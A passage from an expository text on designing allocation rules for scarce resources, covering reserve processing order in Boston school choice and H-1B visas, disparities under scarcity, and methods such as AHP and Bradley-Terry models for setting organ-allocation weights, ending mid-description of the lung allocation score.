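Urgency accounts for half the points but only a twentieth of the influence, because the patients on this list differ little in urgency. The most urgent patient scores 0.04 higher on urgency than the least urgent, which gives a lead of 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 points, the same as six extra months of waiting.

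The measure is rough because it ignores correlation. If urgent patients also tend to have waited longer, raising either weight helps the same people. The measure also describes how a rule works only on a particular list. If Ana rejoined the list, urgency would matter a great deal again, even with the same weights. Designers therefore have to check effective weights against real candidates, and again when the pool changes. The blood-type points in the American lung score, covered in a later section, show why.

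The British liver score gives its two survival models equal nominal weight, but the waiting-list model largely determines the order of patients.

### Boston's reserved seats

Some rules protect a group with a reserve (a number of units set aside for its members) instead of points. Members usually qualify for the open units too, so someone has to decide whether to fill the reserved or the open units first.

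Suppose a school has 10 seats and reserves 5 for children who live nearby. Twenty children apply, and a lottery ranks them so that neighbours and non-neighbours alternate, starting with a neighbour.

| How the school fills its seats | Neighbours in reserved seats | Neighbours in open seats | Neighbours admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | none | 5 of 10 | 5 |
| Reserved seats first | 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 |
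| Two reserved seats, then the open seats, then three reserved | 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 |
| Open seats first | 5 | 3 of 5 | 8 |

When the school fills the reserved seats first, they go to the neighbours in lottery places 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, all of whom would have got in anyway. The neighbours who remain have worse numbers than the five best-placed outsiders, who take every open seat. The reserve achieves nothing. When the open seats go first, the luckiest neighbours win some of them on their own numbers, and the reserve is still there for five others. (If an outsider heads the lottery, the last figure is 7 instead of 8.)

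For years Boston assigned school seats in the first of these ways without knowing it. In 1999 the school committee cut the share of seats that gave priority to children in a school's "walk zone" from all of them to half, as a compromise between families who wanted neighbourhood schools and families who wanted more choice. The official policy was that "half of the seats at a given school are subject to walk zone ..." (quoted in Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013, *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*), but nobody discussed which half to fill first.

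*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, reran the assignment under other rules using families' preference lists and lottery numbers from 2009 to 2012. The lists could be reused because Boston's algorithm gives families no reason to misstate what they want. In K1, a main entry grade for elementary school, abolishing neighbourhood priority would have changed the result for only 252 of 8,333 applicants, or 3 percent. Extending it to every seat would have changed the result for 19 percent, so families' preference for local schools cannot by itself explain the first figure.

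| Percentage of applicants assigned to a walk-zone school | No priority | Boston's actual rule | Half the seats reserved, open seats first | Priority at every seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade K1 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| Grade K2 | 47.2 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| Grade 6 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 44.5 |

In K1, filling the open seats before the reserved ones, instead of after, moves 691 children into walk-zone schools. That is about three-quarters of the effect of going from no priority to priority everywhere. Dur and colleagues also calculated that a reserve of between 5 and 10 percent, with the open seats filled first, would have produced the actual results of the policy Boston advertised as 50-50.

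A fresh lottery for the open seats would have done little to fix this. It would have replaced the remaining neighbours' bad lottery numbers, but they would still have been outnumbered, because many neighbours had already taken reserved seats. Under the reserved-first rule, 48.4 percent of K1 applicants are assigned to walk-zone schools with separate lotteries, compared with 46.6 percent with a single lottery.

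The fault came from a programming convenience. According to Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, the school system's software team represented each school as two half-size schools, one with walk-zone priority and one without. Families had ranked schools, not halves, so the programmers had to invent an order for the halves for every child, and they put the walk-zone half first. This order matters to the next child in line, even though a child does not care which kind of seat they get.

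Sönmez, one of the researchers, took the findings to officials and the city's advisory committee in January 2013, during a long public dispute over a new assignment plan. Supporters of neighbourhood schools wanted the order corrected, while supporters of wider choice wanted to keep it or drop the reserve, partly because the new plan already limited each family to a menu of schools based on its address. Officials proposed a compromise that would fill half the reserved seats first and half last, like the third row of the invented example. The committee recommended leaving the rule alone until it had been studied further. The superintendent, Carol Johnson, rejected that too, because people believed the priority helped children attend schools near home when it did not. The city abolished walk-zone priority from the 2013–14 school year. The audit thus ended a misleading promise, but the neighbours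 never got the advantage the 1999 policy had offered.

### When the order is a policy choice

Filling reserved places first guarantees the group a minimum number of places, which has no effect if the group would have won that many anyway. Filling them last gives the group places in addition to those it wins in open competition. Either policy can be sensible, and Sönmez notes that India's Supreme Court distinguished the two in 1992 and assigned them to different kinds of protected group. The size of the reserve alone does not show which policy is intended.

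American work visas show how much can depend on processing order. A 2004 law provided for 85,000 H-1B visas a year for skilled foreign workers, with 20,000 reserved for people with advanced degrees from American institutions. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025), in *Immigration Lottery Design*, modelled the law's main requirements and found that rules meeting all of them can differ by as many as 14,000 in the number of visas they give to advanced-degree holders in an average year. The immigration agency used four such rules between the fiscal years 2005 and 2020. Only the last change, which followed an executive order by President Trump and put the unreserved visas first, received much publicity. The agency expected it to add up to 5,340 workers with advanced degrees. Two earlier changes, apparently made for logistical reasons, had shifted more visas than that, and the 2020 rule only restored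 the advantage that advanced-degree holders had in 2005.

*Reversing Reserves* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2020) reports an online experiment with a representative American sample. About 40 percent of subjects chose among reserve systems as if processing order made no difference, and hardly anyone showed a full understanding of its effect. The paper suggests that this confusion helps explain otherwise surprising decisions in real reserve systems. The confusion also limits what surveys and public consultations can establish, since people who approve a 50 percent reserve may not know which policy they have approved.

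At a single school with one reserve, moving a reserved seat later in the processing order never reduces the number of eligible children admitted. Across a whole city it can reduce that number, because a child who loses a place at one school may displace someone at the next. Dur and colleagues constructed examples of this but found no sign of it in Boston. Overlapping reserves complicate matters further. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), a study of school choice in Chile, describes a student who qualifies for only one of two reserves and gets in under one order but not the other. The student takes an open seat, and the order changes who is left to compete for it. According to the survey *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), theorists have begun to derive the order from stated principles instead of leaving it to programmers.

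### Strict ranking and fixed shares

A reserve holds a set number of places for a group. An agency can also divide its whole supply into fixed shares, one for each category of claimant, or rank the categories and serve them strictly in that order. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares these two designs, using homelessness services as its main example.

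Let B be the number of units, nᵢ the number of people in category i, and Aᵢ the number of people in all the categories above it. Strict ranking serves each category in full until the units run out, and people in the category where that happens have equal chances. A person in category i therefore receives a unit with probability

Pᵢ = (B − Aᵢ) / nᵢ, but never below 0 or above 1.

Under fixed shares, category i gets a share wᵢ of the units, whatever the total, and the probability is

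Pᵢ = wᵢB / nᵢ, but never above 1.

The categories may be levels of need, while the people in them also belong to social groups. The rate of receipt for group s is the average chance of its members:

Gₛ = Σᵢ nᵢₛPᵢ / Nₛ

Here nᵢₛ is the number of the group's members in category i, and Nₛ is the size of the group.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, 100 of them in the top category. The population consists of two groups of 500, one with 60 members in the top category and the other with 40. With 550 units, strict ranking serves all 100 top-category people and half of the other 900. The first group's rate is (60 + 440 × 0.5) / 500 = 56 percent, and the second's is (40 + 460 × 0.5) / 500 = 54 percent. With 100 units, only the top category gets anything, and the rates are 12 and 8 percent. The table adds two other supply levels and a fixed-share rule that gives the top category 30 percent of the units:

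| Units | Strict ranking: rates | Gap in points | Ratio | Fixed shares: rates | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | 56.0% and 54.0% | 2.0 | 1.04 | 49.6% and 47.4% | 2.3 | 1.05 |
| 300 | 31.6% and 28.4% | 3.1 | 1.11 | 31.3% and 28.7% | 2.7 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 12.0% and 8.0% | 4.0 | 1.50 | 10.4% and 9.6% | 0.9 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 1.2% and 0.8% | 0.4 | 1.50 | 1.0% and 1.0% | 0.1 | 1.09 |

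As supply falls under strict ranking, the ratio rises to 1.5 and stays there, while the gap rises to 4 points and then almost disappears. A report that gave only the gap would show the rule becoming fairer as supply fell from 100 units to 10, even though the ratio would show no change.

Multiplying the gap by the size of a group gives the number of people affected. At 10 units, a gap of 0.4 percentage points in a group of 500 affects two people. The ratio compares one person's chances with another's, and Moon and Guha argue that this is closer to what someone in the queue experiences. They illustrate it with shelter data from Toronto and an invented rule that puts families ahead of single adults. If only 5 percent of people get housing, refugee claimants have a 5.5 percent chance and others 4.4 percent. The gap is only about 1.1 percentage points, but refugee claimants are 26 percent more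 likely to get a home. If families instead get a fixed 70 percent of the homes and single adults 30 percent, the advantage falls to 13 percent.

The ratio can mislead too. At 10 units in the table, the rule turns away 98.8 percent of one group and 99.2 percent of the other, so a ratio of refusals would be close to 1, suggesting near-perfect equality. Moon and Guha also say that ratios can become arbitrarily large under scarcity, but this is true only when a group has almost nobody in the top category. Otherwise the ratio rises no higher than the groups' relative presence in that category, which is 60 to 40 in the example.

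Fixed shares keep the ratio down, but with 100 units they serve only 30 of the 100 people in the top category, while strict ranking serves them all. With 550 units, fixed shares leave 65 unused, because the top category's share exceeds the number of people in it and this simple version of the rule does not pass the surplus on. If 50 more people join the top category when there are 550 units, strict ranking still serves everyone in it but cuts everyone else's chance from 50 to 44 percent, whereas fixed shares leave that chance unchanged.

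### Accuracy under scarcity

Most rules give each person a score instead of sorting people into a few categories. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) extends the argument to scores and adds the surprising claim that a more accurate ranking widens the disparity between groups when supply is short.

In their model, true risk Z follows a bell curve in each of two groups, with the same spread and with averages that differ by Δ. The agency sees only a noisy score:

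Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here ε is random noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the accuracy of the ranking. Everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff t is served. The disparity D is the higher-risk group's chance of exceeding t divided by the other group's chance. In the scores, the groups' averages differ by ρΔ, because noise blurs part of the real difference. Far out in the tail, the height of a bell curve falls faster and faster, so the same shift between two curves produces a larger and larger ratio. For high cutoffs this gives

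ln D ≈ tρΔ + a constant

so D grows exponentially in the product of scarcity, accuracy and the difference between the groups.

The ratio grows exponentially with the cutoff, but the cutoff rises slowly as supply shrinks. In the study's simulation, where the groups average 0.8 and 0.3 and the ranking is perfectly accurate, serving 5 percent of people gives a ratio of about 2.9. Under the same model, cutting supply to 1 percent would raise it only to about 3.9.

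Moon and colleagues then tested the pattern on two real datasets. The first covered 583 families at a Toronto child welfare agency. A language model labelled whether each of 37,201 case notes recorded progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes without progress. The average score was 0.443 for families with the agency's inner-city teams and 0.385 for the rest. The second dataset came from an American cancer registry and covered 16,820 Black and 118,662 White patients. A model that did not use race predicted each patient's risk of dying from breast cancer within five years. The average predicted risk was 0.418 for Black patients and 0.325 for White patients.

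| Share of people served | Simulation: higher-risk and lower-risk group | Ratio | Child welfare: inner and outer Toronto | Ratio | Breast cancer: Black and White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.4% and 92.6% | 1.1 | 97.0% and 93.9% | 1.0 | 96.8% and 94.8% | 1.0 |
| 45% | 54.8% and 35.2% | 1.6 | 49.7% and 42.9% | 1.2 | 58.7% and 43.1% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 32.9% and 17.1% | 1.9 | 32.6% and 21.5% | 1.5 | 37.3% and 23.3% | 1.6 |
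| 5% | 7.4% and 2.6% | 2.9 | 9.1% and 3.2% | 2.9 | 8.8% and 4.5% | 2.0 |

The effect of scarcity appears in both datasets, although the child welfare figures at 5 percent are based on about 30 families. Both tests used simulated selections, not records of an agency giving out help this way.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Moon and colleagues varied accuracy by adding random noise to the finished scores, and the ratios flattened. That result was almost certain, because adding noise to any score on which two groups differ brings their selection rates closer together. The test does not show what happens when an agency replaces a poor model with a better one. The better model may correct an error that mostly affected one group, as when Obermeyer and colleagues changed the prediction target from cost to illness.

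### Whether the disparity is a fault

A defender of strict ranking can reply that a rule meant to help the worst off should favour a group with more of them in it, and most strongly when supply is scarcest. The breast cancer data support this reply, since Black patients died of the disease within five years at nearly twice the rate of White patients (10.7 percent against 5.5 percent). At 5 percent supply the model selects Black patients at twice the rate of White patients, so the disparity in selection roughly matches the difference in death rates. Adding noise would narrow the disparity by passing over people who were more likely to die.

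Moon and colleagues accept part of this. They use "disadvantaged group" to mean one that the allocation disfavours, whatever its position in society, and they say their result does not settle whether a disparity is good or bad. The reply works only if the score measures need equally well in both groups, which is harder to believe of the child welfare data. Inner-city families may be in more trouble, or their caseworkers may write notes that a language model rates as showing less progress. If the notes explain the difference in scores, scarcity magnifies a difference in how caseworkers write.

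Lotteries are the obvious way to avoid the disparity, and the invented population shows what they cost. The table compares four rules with 100 units to give out. The third ranks people more finely and draws lots among the top 200, assuming that the second hundred come equally from both groups:

| Rule | People served in the top category, out of 100 | Rates for the two groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
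| Strict ranking | 100 | 12.0% and 8.0% | 1.50 |
| Fixed shares, 30 percent to the top category | 30 | 10.4% and 9.6% | 1.09 |
| Lottery among the top 200 | 50 on average | 11.0% and 9.0% | 1.22 |
| Lottery among all 1,000 | 10 on average | 10.0% and 10.0% | 1.00 |

A lottery among everyone makes the groups equal at every level of supply, but it leaves nine-tenths of the people in greatest need with nothing. Few norms would allow that if the top category marks a real difference in need. If the score cannot reliably distinguish the 100 highest-ranked people from the next 100, a lottery among those 200 gives up much less of the priority for people in greater need. It also resembles the AMA's advice to use a lottery when patients do not differ substantially. Moon and colleagues suggest such bands, or weighted lotteries, as ways to make allocation deliberately imprecise. Either seems better than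 keeping an inaccurate model for its noise, because a noisy score is also a lottery, and nobody has chosen or published its odds.

Their other proposal is a stress test. Besides checking a model for bias, an agency would report the ratio between groups' rates of receipt across a range of plausible supply levels and accuracies, to show how the rule would behave if its budget shrank. The ratio alone would be a poor summary, for the reasons above. The report would also need the rates themselves and the share of the neediest people served, since a full lottery passes any test of equal rates. The test would take little work, because the agency already has the scores and only has to move the cutoff. An agency that tested the invented rule only at 550 units would report rates of 56 and 54 percent. If supply were later cut to 100 units, one group would have a 50 percent better chance than the other,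 and an auditor who compared the code before and after the cut would find no change.

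## Turning values into weights

Medical facts alone cannot determine weights like the three used by the invented hospital, so designers turn to people's judgments. Some ask participants how much more important one attribute is than another, and others show them pairs of patients and infer the weights from the participants' choices. A newer approach starts with the results people want and calculates the weights that would produce them.

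### Comparing attributes in pairs

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) in the 1970s. Participants look at two attributes at a time and say which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone judges A three times as important as B and five times as important as C, and B twice as important as C. The analyst enters these answers in a table, with the reciprocals in the mirror-image cells:

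| | A | B | C | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.65 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.23 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so A's mean is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three (3.804) gives the weights. Saaty's procedure uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

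The three answers don't quite fit together. If A is three times as important as B and five times as important as C, then B should be 5/3, or 1.67, times as important as C, and the participant said 2. To measure such mismatches, the analyst multiplies the table by the weights, divides each result by the matching weight and averages the answers. This average, called λ, equals the number of attributes n if the judgments are perfectly consistent, and is larger if they are not. The consistency ratio is

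CR = (λ − n) / ((n − 1) × RI)

where RI is the average value of (λ − n) / (n − 1) for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three attributes. Here λ is 3.004 and the ratio is 0.003, far below Saaty's usual limit of 0.10. If the same person had called C twice as important as B, the ratio would be 0.14, and the analyst would normally ask them to think again.

The consistency check in the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) catches careless or confused answers, but someone who has misunderstood the question can easily pass it. Participants are most likely to misunderstand what "three times as important" means. An attribute's weight sets the most it can add to the score, so the comparison has no definite meaning until participants know what earns full marks on each attribute.

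### How the kidney and liver committees used the answers

OPTN's kidney and pancreas committees tried to solve this problem by describing extreme cases. Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, explain that participants had to imagine two patients who were identical except for the attributes being compared. For instance, one might be about to lose all access to dialysis, while the other was extremely hard to match. The kidney exercise had eight attributes, which made 28 pairs to compare.

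Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reported 431 participants, of whom 65 percent worked at transplant hospitals, 10 percent were patients or their relatives and 1 percent came from the general public or elsewhere. Because hospital staff dominated the totals, Larkin also reported results with all six groups weighted equally. This correction strongly favors the smallest groups. Judging by the percentages, about four people from the general public or elsewhere counted as much as about 280 hospital staff.

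Participants gave the most weight to medical urgency and the least to closeness to the donor hospital. They split over whether a child or a past organ donor should come first. In April, Larkin reported "variability in the weights" between the groups, while in August the committees described the same exercise as showing "general consistency".

Some written comments gave reasons that no rating from 1 to 9 could express. One living donor recalled being promised a move to the top of the list if they ever needed a transplant, and thought that anything less would be bad faith. Others wanted children to come first for the best kidneys and hard-to-match adults for the rest, which a single fixed weight cannot do. The committees' draft score allows for this by multiplying some weights by a factor that depends on the kidney's quality.

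Before the exercise closed, Larkin and White said that the committees would not have to follow the majority, because any proposal had to comply with federal law. The committees then sent five scenarios for simulation. One reproduced current policy and one stayed close to the AHP results. Another raised the weight of placement efficiency from 10 to 30 percent, although participants had ranked it last. The committees meant the scenarios as tests of extremes, not as proposals, but the choice shows that they felt free to depart from the participants' weights.

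A similar exercise for livers in early 2023 drew 1,033 participants, and OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (2023) lists patients and caregivers as the largest group. According to OPTN, a committee member asked at a meeting that May whether 1,033 answers should count at all when transplantation affects so many more people. The vice chair replied that the committee's job was to incorporate the results into its own preferences. *Negotiating Values* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) describes a general shift in this direction, in which the AHP numbers influenced the lung score, but for later organs the exercises became more important as a way to gather comments from a wider public.

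### Learning from choices between patients

Most people can say which of two patients they would help, even though few can say whether urgency matters three or four times as much as waiting. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used such choices to set priorities in a kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Often several sets are equally large, and the algorithm uses the priorities to choose between them.

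The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age, health-related behaviour and general health were the most popular. The researchers gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Combining these values gives eight possible patients, who form 28 pairs. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, making 8,092 choices.

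To turn the choices into scores, the study used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each patient i has a positive score pᵢ, and the probability that a participant chooses i over j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

If one patient's score is twice another's, the model predicts that two-thirds of people will choose the first. Only the ratios matter, so the researchers set the top score at 1 and software found the other scores that best fitted the answers:

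| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 |
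| Aged 70, drank heavily, cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Participants held heavy drinking against patients more than cancer. A second version of the model estimated a multiplier for each attribute: about 0.29 for cancer, 0.13 for heavy drinking and 0.09 for being 70. (The published table appears to attach some of the resulting scores to the wrong patients. Its figure for the 70-year-old with no other disadvantage is exactly the cancer multiplier times the drinking multiplier.)

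The scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, so a score four times as high does not mean that a patient's life is worth four times as much. If nearly everyone prefers one patient only slightly, the model still produces a huge gap between the scores. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also never asked participants to choose between helping different numbers of people. They therefore used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of swaps.

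Even so, in simulations of five years of daily matching, the adapted algorithm matched the top type of patient nearly twice as often as the bottom type, while the standard algorithm treated all eight types alike. Both algorithms found a kidney for about 61.7 percent of patients. Almost all of the difference between types was among pairs with a patient of blood type O or a donor of type AB, which are the hardest to match. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps that priority made little difference.

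The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the matches hardly changed. When scores only break ties, the matches depend almost entirely on the order of the scores. This does not hold for a points rule, in which the size of a weight determines how much of one attribute makes up for a lack of another.

### Models that vote on food donations

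Freedman and colleagues merged everyone's answers into one set of scores, but in *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues kept each person's values separate until the last step. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation, and the closest may not be the one whose clients need it most.

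Donors, drivers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and similar facts. Software then fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the fitted model and keep whichever represented them better. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives each recipient points according to its place in each ranking.

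Suppose five models rank three recipients and a Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Three models rank a pantry first, a school second and a shelter last. The other two rank the school first, the shelter second and the pantry last. The school gets the food with 7 points, against 6 for the pantry and 2 for the shelter, although most of the models ranked the pantry first. A Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options that a bare majority likes best, so choosing the voting method is also a value judgment, as is deciding how many votes each group gets. In Pittsburgh, the participants set the groups' shares themselves and gave the largest to the charity's staff.

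*WeBuildAI* reports that taking part improved procedural fairness and that participants felt confident the models represented their beliefs. Both findings come from one small organisation, and the method took far more of each participant's time than an online survey does. Its practical advantage over a merged score is that an outsider can still inspect one driver's model and see where it differs from the staff's.

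### Choosing the outcomes first

A committee that starts with AHP or a choice survey sets its weights first and learns later how they affect patients. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with OPTN's kidney committee that reversed this order. The team simulated thousands of possible policies in advance and recorded the results, so that committee members could compare them and then look up the weights that would produce the results they preferred.

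Simulating one year of kidney allocation used to take more than six hours, so a committee could test only a few ideas. The team's new algorithm runs the same model in about 15 seconds, and the team reports graphical results from 50,000 simulations. Run one after another, these would take about nine days, compared with about 34 years at the old speed. The team also built an interactive website where committee members could explore the results and run the optimisation themselves.

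An invented example with four policies shows how the choice works:

| Policy | Weights: urgency, proximity, waiting | Deaths on the list per year | Typical distance an organ travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 100 | 400 miles |
| Q | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 104 | 250 miles |
| R | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 112 | 260 miles |
| S | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 125 | 120 miles |

On these two measures nobody has a reason to choose R, because Q has fewer deaths and less travel. The other three form what economists call the efficient frontier: improving one result means accepting a worse one on the other. A committee that will not accept distances above 300 miles should take Q. In general, the software looks for the weights w that minimise deaths D(w) while keeping travel T(w) within a limit:

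minimise D(w), subject to T(w) ≤ Tₘₐₓ and Σₖ wₖ = 1

*Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* describes a search for priority weights that reduce deaths without adding to the current travel burden.

People can probably judge outcomes better than points. Going from P to Q moves a tenth of the weight from urgency to proximity, and hardly anyone could say whether that is a lot. The same change results in four more deaths and 150 fewer miles per organ, which surgeons, patients and accountants can all debate. Points can also mislead, since an attribute with half the nominal weight can have almost no effect on the ranking. When the liver committee discussed its priorities in May 2023, members talked about outcomes without prompting. They wanted no increase in deaths on the waiting list, and one suggested a constraint that travel must not get worse.

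Still, a person must choose between P and Q by deciding whether four lives are worth the travel, and that decision depends on the same values that AHP was supposed to measure. The committee also sees only the outcomes that somebody chose to count, so a table of deaths and miles won't show it a broken promise to a living donor. And two sets of weights can produce the same totals while putting different people first, so a committee that looks only at totals may leave the choice between Ana and Ben to the optimiser.

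The predicted outcomes also depend on the accuracy of the simulation. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that hospitals and procurement organisations respond strategically to each new policy, so models trained on past behaviour can mislead. If hospitals changed which organs they accept under policy Q, the committee could have chosen its weights based on a wrong prediction of 104 deaths.

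### Unstable answers and hidden disagreement

Small changes in wording can shift people's answers. Four days after the kidney exercise opened, OPTN revised its description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the kidney would need a very long flight to reach the other patient. Early and late participants therefore weighed slightly different things. Freedman and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their first survey. Only nine people suggested counting a patient's criminal record, but perhaps 30 would have said yes if asked directly. The instructions also gave age as an example, which probably helped it rank first.

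Such shifts matter most when scores are close. Ana's lead over Ben was so narrow that moving 0.02 of weight from urgency to benefit would put Ben ahead. Designers can reduce some of these effects, as Freedman and colleagues did when they reversed the patients' on-screen order for half of the participants. Designers can also publish how the ranking changes with the weights. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution* describes tools that let people alter a weight and see the resulting match run.

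People are also often undecided. Participants in the kidney-exchange study had to choose one patient from every pair, so those with no preference could only guess. They spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, about 15 seconds per decision. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues gave the same people the same kidney dilemmas ten times over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers roughly 10–20% of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) and found that some changed their minds as they talked, or felt unsure because they wanted more information about the patients. Many also used rules of thumb instead of weighing every attribute, so a weighted sum may describe their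 choices but not how they reason.

Surveys are still useful, since most answers stayed the same and random guesses tend to cancel out in a large sample. But a weight of 0.23 looks more precise than the judgments behind it. Some researchers let participants express hesitation. *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria* uses a "fuzzy" version of AHP, in which experts' judgments enter the calculation as degrees of support instead of single numbers. A committee could also allow ties or an "undecided" answer, and report a range for each weight.

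Averaging creates a different problem, because it can produce a view that nobody holds. If half of the participants call children five times as important as past donors and the other half say the reverse, the geometric mean of their ratios is 1, and the two attributes get equal weight. The result would be the same if every participant considered them equally important. Larkin's report mentions this effect. Disagreement within the groups was one reason so many of the kidney comparisons came out as moderate preferences or near-equal balances.

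Scores merged from people's choices have the opposite fault: they can turn a modest majority into an absolute rule. The scores in the kidney-exchange study imply that about 30 percent of people would help the young heavy drinker before the young patient with cancer in remission, but the algorithm breaks every simple tie between those two in favour of the patient with cancer. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), a follow-up, criticises pooled scores for this and proposes drawing the weights at random from the views that participants expressed, so that minority views win some of the time. Two identical patients could then get different priority on different days because of whose values the computer drew, which would be hard to explain to the one who lost. Publishing each group's results separately, as Larkin did, at least lets a committee see the disagreement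 before deciding what to do about it.

### The Seattle committee and the limits of public opinion

The most serious objection is that people may sincerely and consistently want something unjust, a problem that better surveys would not remove. The best-known example comes from dialysis. In the early 1960s the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center could treat only a few of the people who would die without dialysis. Doctors screened out those they thought medically unsuitable and left the remaining choices to a committee of seven, most of them lay people, so that the community would share the decision. The members served anonymously and included a minister, a lawyer, a banker, a housewife and a labour leader.

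The committee members had no formula. The journalist Shana Alexander reported in *Life* magazine in 1962 that they considered a candidate's age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and future potential. They also discussed churchgoing and service to the community. Critics said the committee was measuring people against its own middle-class values. Sanders and Dukeminier remarked in a 1968 law review article that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Congress largely removed the need for such choices in 1972, when it extended Medicare, the federal insurance programme, to most people with kidney failure.

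Only seven people chose the criteria in this case, so it does not prove that the public would have chosen the same ones. The first survey by Freedman and colleagues gives some reason to think that many people still would. Among the 100 participants, 18 wanted to count whether a patient had dependants and 5 objected. For criminal record the numbers were 9 and 4, and for contribution to society 7 and 3. All three attributes passed the researchers' basic test, which was that more people favoured an attribute than opposed it. They were left out only because the researchers kept just the three most popular attributes.

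The usual reply is to limit which attributes people may vote on. Freedman and colleagues argue that leaving race out of the patient descriptions prevents an algorithm from learning to use it, though they accept that subtler bias can remain. Federal regulation already limits how far OPTN's committees can count a patient's location. The AMA's ban on considering social worth would have ruled out much of what the Seattle committee discussed. Its ban on counting a patient's own contribution to the illness makes the drinking attribute in the kidney-exchange study hard to defend, because the researchers chose drinking as a controllable behaviour that can contribute to kidney disease. Participants endorsed the broader category that includes drinking, health-related behaviour, by 53 to 5.

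Public opinion can do more to justify a weight than to justify an attribute. When the law requires a rule to respect both urgency and the best use of organs but sets no ratio between them, someone has to pick a number, and medical training is no basis for deciding whether urgency should get 0.4 or 0.5. For that choice, the considered judgment of the people who will live under the rule is a better reason than a committee's taste. But this argument depends on participants who represent those people, and 431 volunteers, two-thirds of them hospital staff, do not. Larkin's report warns that the exercise "is not a public opinion survey". Krütli and colleagues' point that no rule lasts without majority support is about whether a rule will survive, and an unjust rule can stay popular for decades.

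Using a permitted attribute can still unintentionally disadvantage a group. Tissue matching between donor and patient is medically relevant and helps some kidneys last longer, so any reasonable filter would allow it. But good matches may be less common for patients from some ethnic minorities, and Larkin and White report that the working group did not know how points for matching would affect these patients. The group accepted the points on condition that simulations would be used to check for such disparities.

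## Testing a rule by simulation and monitoring it in use

A simulation can miss the kind of harm that the kidney working group relied on it to find. A simulation of lung allocation predicted more transplants for a group of patients who then received fewer. OPTN corrected that mistake within seven months. Its next change to the lung score, in November 2025, went against the advice of its lung committee.

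### The lung score

The lung Composite Allocation Score took effect on 9 March 2023. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, sets out the original weights, which the lung committee had reached with the help of an analytic hierarchy exercise:

| Part of the score | Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 25 | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant |
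| Post-transplant survival | 25 | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant |
| Candidate biology | 15 | A blood type, height or set of antibodies that rules out many donors (5 each) |
| Patient access | 25 | Being under 18 (20) or having donated an organ in the past (5) |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's |

Urgency earns points on a steep curve. If d is the number of days that a candidate can expect to live out of the next 365 without a transplant, the points are

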